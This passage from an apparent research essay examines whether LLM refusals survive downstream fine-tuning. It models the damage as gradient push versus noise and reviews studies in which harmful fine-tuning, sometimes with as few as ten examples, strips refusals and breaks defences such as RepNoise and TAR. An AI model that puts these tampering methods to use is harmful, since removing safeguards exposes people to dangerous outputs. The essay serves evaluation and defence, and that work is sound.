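Watts and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes a small step that increases the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Using it for the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after training on mathematics and by 35% after instruction training, but didn't help after training on music data. They leave open whether the benefits extend to reinforcement learning, preference training and adapters such as LoRA.

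*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares a constant learning rate with several decaying schedules at larger scale. It uses the best fine-tuning rate for each model and averages scores for instruction-following, knowledge and truthfulness. The table compares the constant rate with the best decaying schedule on each measure. "Mid-training" is an extra stage on selected data before fine-tuning.

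| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 worse | 0.3 points better |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 worse | 1.1 points better |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | 0.062 worse | 0.8 points better |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | 0.102 worse | 1.1 points better |

Some of these gains are small, but all four are in the same direction. The 8-billion-parameter model whose learning rate decayed only in mid-training had the best loss and scores before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning it scored 2.5 points lower than the model whose learning rate never decayed.

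The learning rate used during fine-tuning also matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* finds that four models with about a billion parameters lose more general ability at higher rates, even when they reach the same fine-tuning loss. Gradient flow can't explain this, because changing the rate would only change how fast the weights follow the same path. The likely cause is step size, since within a step the change in the model's representations grew in proportion to the step's length, while the improvement in loss levelled off. The experiment didn't separate this effect from gradient noise.

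### The missing experiments on behaviour

All of these studies measure loss, benchmark scores or internal representations. None trains a model to refuse under one schedule and then measures how long the refusal lasts under further training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared 29 schedules by their effect on behaviour, but it tested what the models learned in that run, not how long they retained it.

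The results on loss may not carry over to refusals. A short decay in pretraining flattens the pretraining loss, but a developer adds refusals later, and their sensitivity depends on their own Fisher matrix. Sharpness could rise for the pretraining loss and fall for refusals, or the reverse, much as Guo and colleagues found that safety training made refusals less sensitive in most layers.

Researchers could directly test whether learning-rate decay during safety training makes refusals more fragile. They would train copies of a model to refuse, some with a constant rate and some with decay, then pair copies with equal refusal margins, one from each group, and give both the same further training. Without matched margins, a larger margin alone would probably make one copy's refusals last longer.

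Another experiment would vary the learning-rate schedule of the further training. Linear decay to zero over 6,000 steps has the same push sum (the sum of the learning rates) as 3,000 steps at the constant peak rate, and the same noise sum (the sum of their squares) as 2,000. The average margin after the decaying run should match the 3,000-step run if a steady push causes the damage, and the 2,000-step run if accumulated noise does. Averaging the weights over the last few dozen steps of each run would reduce the effect of fluctuations in steep directions on the comparison. If all three runs end with the same margin, the damage probably happened early, while their learning rates were still almost equal.

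## Judging what downstream users' fine-tuning will do

A developer who releases a model's weights does not know what data later users will train on, or which optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps they will choose. Using the SDE requires all five, but the developer can answer some questions with fewer.

### What the developer can work out in advance

Whether push or noise does more damage depends mainly on the data. Let g be the overlap ∇b·∇L, as before, and let s be the standard deviation of the same dot product across single training examples. With batches of B fresh examples, n steps of SGD lower b by about ηgn and scatter it by about ηs√(n/B). The ratio of push to noise is

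(g/s)√(nB).

The ratio of push to noise doesn't depend on the learning rate, and nB is the number of examples processed. If g is a twentieth of s, the push and the noise are equal after 400 examples, and after 10,000 the push is five times as large as the noise. Adam gives the same ratio in the simple model where gradient noise dominates. Repeating a small dataset raises the ratio further because, with shuffling, the noise largely cancels in each epoch.

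Whether the behaviour survives also depends on ηn, the total learning rate. Users who want a working model can't raise η without limit. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched for the training settings that made models most harmful. When they ignored side effects, the settings they found cut Qwen3-8B's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. They therefore count only settings that lower a model's score by at most a tenth of its original value.

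The number of steps has no such natural limit. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that one study's 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a fairly small model cost about $200. Its author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed to remove a safeguard changes with model size.

The main obstacle is that the developer doesn't know the users' data, and so can bound the push only by its worst case. Adam moves each weight by at most about η per step, so n steps can lower a linear b by about ηn times the sum of the absolute entries of ∇b. Suppose ∇b has length 1 and similar entries across 8 billion weights. The sum is then about 89,000. At η = 0.00001, the worst data would use up a margin of 5 in six steps, so the bound, though correct, rules out almost nothing.

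The size of the noise is easier to estimate, because under Adam the noise moves a weight by about η√n over n steps at learning rate η, regardless of the data, though the direction of that movement still depends on the data.

### Three kinds of further training

The table gives a forecast for refusals in three situations, based on the ratio above and the evidence from earlier sections.

| Further training | Typical run | What should dominate | How sure |
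|---|---|---|---|
| Short benign adaptation | 100 to 15,000 ordinary examples | Push, with noise deciding close cases | Fairly sure |
| Long domain adaptation | 100,000 steps on varied text | Push at first, perhaps noise later | Unsure |
| Training aimed at the opposite behaviour | Ten to a few thousand chosen examples | Push | Very sure, for models without special defences |

The forecast for hostile training has the most support. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that as few as ten examples can compromise a chat model's safety, as Bach and colleagues recount. If a batch holds all ten examples, every step uses the full dataset, so there is no minibatch noise.

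Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and method. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing it was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most damaging method. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter as the smaller ones.

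The comparison between harmful and benign data is more informative about the cause. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.85 across the malicious methods and 0.35 across the benign ones, although the search was for the most harmful settings in both cases. Benign fine-tuning also produces gradient noise, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

A long domain adaptation is harder to judge. Across a million fresh examples, noise along ∇b outweighs the push only if g averages less than a thousandth of s. That could happen if the push fades once the model has learned the new domain. Noise in other directions can also damage the behaviour through the curvature of b.

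An experiment by Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, gives a rough estimate of when this noise would matter. When they added Gaussian noise to a chat model's weights, its refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, while its usefulness declined slowly. At a constant learning rate of 0.00001, Adam's noise would take about 160,000 steps to move each weight that far. Linear decay of the learning rate would triple this. Other models may tolerate more noise, since Chen and colleagues found that refusals in Qwen2.5-7B usually survive a standard deviation of 0.01, which would take about a million steps to reach at the same constant rate. Gradient noise is also less evenly spread than the Gaussian noise in these experiments, so the figures indicate only that noise could plausibly matter in very long runs. None of the experiments on refusals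 described here trained for that long.

### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

Kim and colleagues also ran the broadest test of how ordinary training settings affect safety. They argue that poor settings cause much of the damage usually blamed on benign data. With their default settings, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly gave an attack success rate of 16.0%. The best combination of learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs reduced this to 4.6% and slightly raised the instruction-following score. Similar tuning reduced the rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a Phi model of similar size.

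These rates probably overstate the benefit for users. The Llama figures come from a keyword test that counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list, including "Hello!". The tuned Llama model also did worse on complex harmless prompts (74.8 against 80.5). Prompts designed to get around refusals still succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% at the default settings.

The general pattern agrees with the SDE. Smaller learning rates and larger batches mostly preserved refusals better. Gradient accumulation, which adds up gradients from several batches before taking a step, had the same effect. This is expected, because the equation treats accumulation as a larger batch.

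But this pattern can't show whether push or noise caused the damage. Kim and colleagues measured training in epochs, so a larger batch also meant fewer steps. Push and noise then shrink together, as they did earlier when the batch size went from 64 to 256 without raising the learning rate. Halving the learning rate also halves both.

Kim and colleagues used AdamW, so the weights should have moved half as far each time the batch size quadrupled, from 16 to 64 and then to 256. Their results can't confirm the halving, because they report attack success rates, which don't change in proportion to a margin, and don't report repeated seeds.

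At a learning rate of 0.00002, training for more epochs lowered the attack success rate from 15.6% to 8.6%, the opposite of the expected direction. A constant push would have continued to weaken refusals, and accumulated noise would not have restored them. The schedule lowered the learning rate in stages, so later epochs may have removed fluctuations in steep directions, or the push may have changed sign as the model learned the data. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the attack success rate stayed high however long training lasted.

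Comparing datasets gives better evidence about the cause. When Kim and colleagues replaced the roughly 15,000 Dolly examples with a similar number from Orca, another set of instructions and answers, the attack success rate was 0.0%. It was 0.19% with 50,000 Orca examples, compared with 18.5% for a similar number from Alpaca. Noise of ordinary size evidently did not remove refusals in the Orca runs.

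The Gaussian experiment supports the same conclusion. One epoch of Dolly at a batch size of 16 takes about 900 steps. Over those steps, Adam's noise at the default learning rate would move a weight by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of the random movement that made refusals disappear. Kim and colleagues suggest that aggressive settings push a model out of its safety basin, but a steady gradient could do this as well as noise.

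### What weight averaging did

Averaging the weights appeared to protect refusals even better than tuning. Kim and colleagues kept a moving average θ̄ of the weights and updated it at every step:

θ̄ ← μθ̄ + (1 − μ)θ.

With μ = 0.25, the attack success rate after training on Dolly fell to 2.7%. The instruction-following score was 4.3, compared with 4.5 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The formula does not explain such a large effect. At μ = 0.25 the average lags only a third of a step behind the current weights, so the two models should behave almost identically. If training instead continued from the averaged weights, this would have the same effect as lowering the learning rate by a quarter.

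The results would make more sense if each step pulled the weights a quarter of the way back to the original model, which would keep them within about three steps' distance of it. This fits Kim and colleagues' description of their method as using the original model's parameters to limit how far training moves the weights. Raising μ to 0.4 brought attack success to zero but lowered the instruction-following score to 3.3, which suggests the weights could no longer move far enough for the model to learn. If this reading is right, the method resembles the pull towards the starting weights that Luo and colleagues tested, and its success is not evidence that averaging out noise protects refusals.

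A developer can recommend such settings to cooperative users but can't enforce them. Kim and colleagues also trained on ten examples that contain no harmful requests but teach the model an obedient persona. The attack success rate was 45.8% with the default settings and zero with tuned ones. A user who wanted the model to comply with harmful requests would have no reason to choose the tuned settings.

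### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA often preserves refusals better than full fine-tuning in short benign runs, but the comparison is rarely fair. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on Alpaca, the two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes.

| Model and number of examples | Attack success, full | Attack success, LoRA | MMLU, full | MMLU, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 | 75.4% | 2.4% | 55.0% | 68.2% |
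| Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 | 71.2% | 44.8% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 | 63.6% | 4.5% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 | 57.9% | 9.1% | 50.6% | 71.7% |

After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the Llama model scored close to 25% on MMLU, about what it would get by guessing. A user who checked the model would probably have lowered the learning rate, which might also have preserved more of its refusals. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning once they tuned the settings for full fine-tuning. Attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 3.7% with LoRA and 4.6% with tuned full fine-tuning, so most of LoRA's advantage over their default full fine-tuning run may come from changing the model less.

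Even that advantage disappears when the user wants to remove refusals. Hossain and colleagues searched for the best settings for harmful LoRA training and harmful full fine-tuning, and found average scores of 0.81 and 0.82 respectively across the models they tested. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also reports that LoRA often compromises safety.

A push would produce roughly this result, because there are many ways to lower a refusal margin by changing billions of weights, and LoRA can still use some of them. The developer can measure g and s for LoRA by taking gradients with respect to the added weights only. At the start of the run, half of the added weights usually have no gradient because the other half are zero, so the developer should take the measurement a few steps later.

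### When the verdict depends on the seed

Some developers have tried to make safeguards that survive later fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two of these defences and found that small changes to the tests reversed the conclusions about whether they lasted.

The first, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions looks like random noise. Its developers reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of such questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each test with five random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

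The second, TAR, is meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring knowledge about biological weapons. Its developers claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 steps of training. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original tests, again with five seeds each. Before any further training, the defended model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, no better than guessing. The original paper reported no recovery in two of the tests and a score of about 45% in the third. In all three, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before the defence was applied.

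In the TAR runs, batch order decided the outcome even though the training was hostile. The SDE still describes these runs poorly. Gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped, so the small-step assumption had failed. A gentler learning-rate schedule removed most of the variation and made recovery reliable, although it reduced the total learning rate, which would imply less recovery in a forecast based on ηn. The defence seems to have worked partly by making the start of training unstable, which may be easy for a later user to correct.

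Results also changed when Qi and colleagues replaced each defence's own training code with a widely used package. In the RepNoise code, the loss included the padding added to make examples equally long, so training followed a different average gradient from the one its developers presumably intended. Training on unrelated data also restored much of the knowledge that had supposedly been removed, so a test limited to harmful data could miss a failure.

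A single test run is therefore weak evidence. If training removes a safeguard with probability 30%, one run will miss this 70% of the time, and five runs will all miss it 17% of the time. A hostile user can repeat the training and keep the most harmful result. Even if a certified bound limited the chance of success to 5% per run, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds could be as high as 64%.

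Later evaluations have not found a defence that holds up. According to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues, researchers often claim that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

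Some defences helped against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. One of them, after tuning, cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every tuned configuration still ended with a score of 0.82 or higher. The push model predicts this result if a defence enlarges the margin or reduces the overlap, because such a defence only delays the loss of safe behaviour.

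### Tests before release

Few developers appear to test thoroughly what downstream users' fine-tuning could do to their models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that public disclosures do not suggest comprehensive evaluations of open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

A developer could start with three datasets, one for each row of the scenario table. The benign set should include data that has damaged refusals in other models, such as Dolly or Alpaca, because testing only on an easy dataset like Orca could make any model look safe. A widely used training package is better than custom code, since downstream users will probably use one too.

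For each dataset, the developer can choose a central setting and vary either the learning rate or the batch size from there. Four learning rates and three batch sizes, with the central setting counted in both, give six settings, or 30 runs per dataset with five seeds each. The runs should cover both LoRA and full fine-tuning if the developer has enough compute for twice as many.

The batch-size test should keep the number of steps fixed instead of the number of epochs. Otherwise push and noise shrink together, as in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. The tests should then distinguish the two causes as follows:

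| Test | What a push predicts | What noise predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds, same settings | Similar loss of margin in every run | Large differences between runs |
| Half the learning rate, trained to the same loss of margin | Twice as many steps | Four times as many steps |
| Four times the batch size with SGD, same steps and learning rate | Same average loss of margin | Half the spread between runs |
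| Four times the batch size with Adam, same steps and learning rate | Up to twice the average loss of margin | About the same spread |

These predictions assume fresh examples and a roughly constant push. With a small repeated dataset, the spread will be smaller than the table suggests, so the developer should compare averages first.

Each run should record the refusal margin many times, not just at the end. *TamperTest* monitors behaviour throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single score. The whole curve is more useful than that score for a forecast because it shows whether the margin is still falling when the test stops.

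Varying one setting at a time misses harmful combinations, so the hostile dataset also needs a search that varies several settings together. The 40 trials per method that Hossain and colleagues used are a reasonable minimum. Because the worst result in such a search may partly reflect chance, the developer should repeat the most damaging settings with new seeds.

The developer should then report ranges and the worst run for each dataset, because averaging over all the settings can hide a failure. For example, the developers of TAR averaged over 28 versions of fine-tuning, and only two of them used LoRA, which broke the defence. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) similarly argues that, in training, developers should control how often safety gets worse instead of controlling average safety.

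The report should also give the number of runs. If the model still refuses after each of five runs at one setting, the chance that a run at that setting removes refusals could still be as high as 45%, with 95% confidence. Ten such runs lower this limit to 26%.

For benign data, a useful report would give the lowest and highest refusal rates, the settings that produced them, and the longest run tested. For hostile data, it would give the smallest number of steps that removed refusals while leaving the model useful, and their cost.
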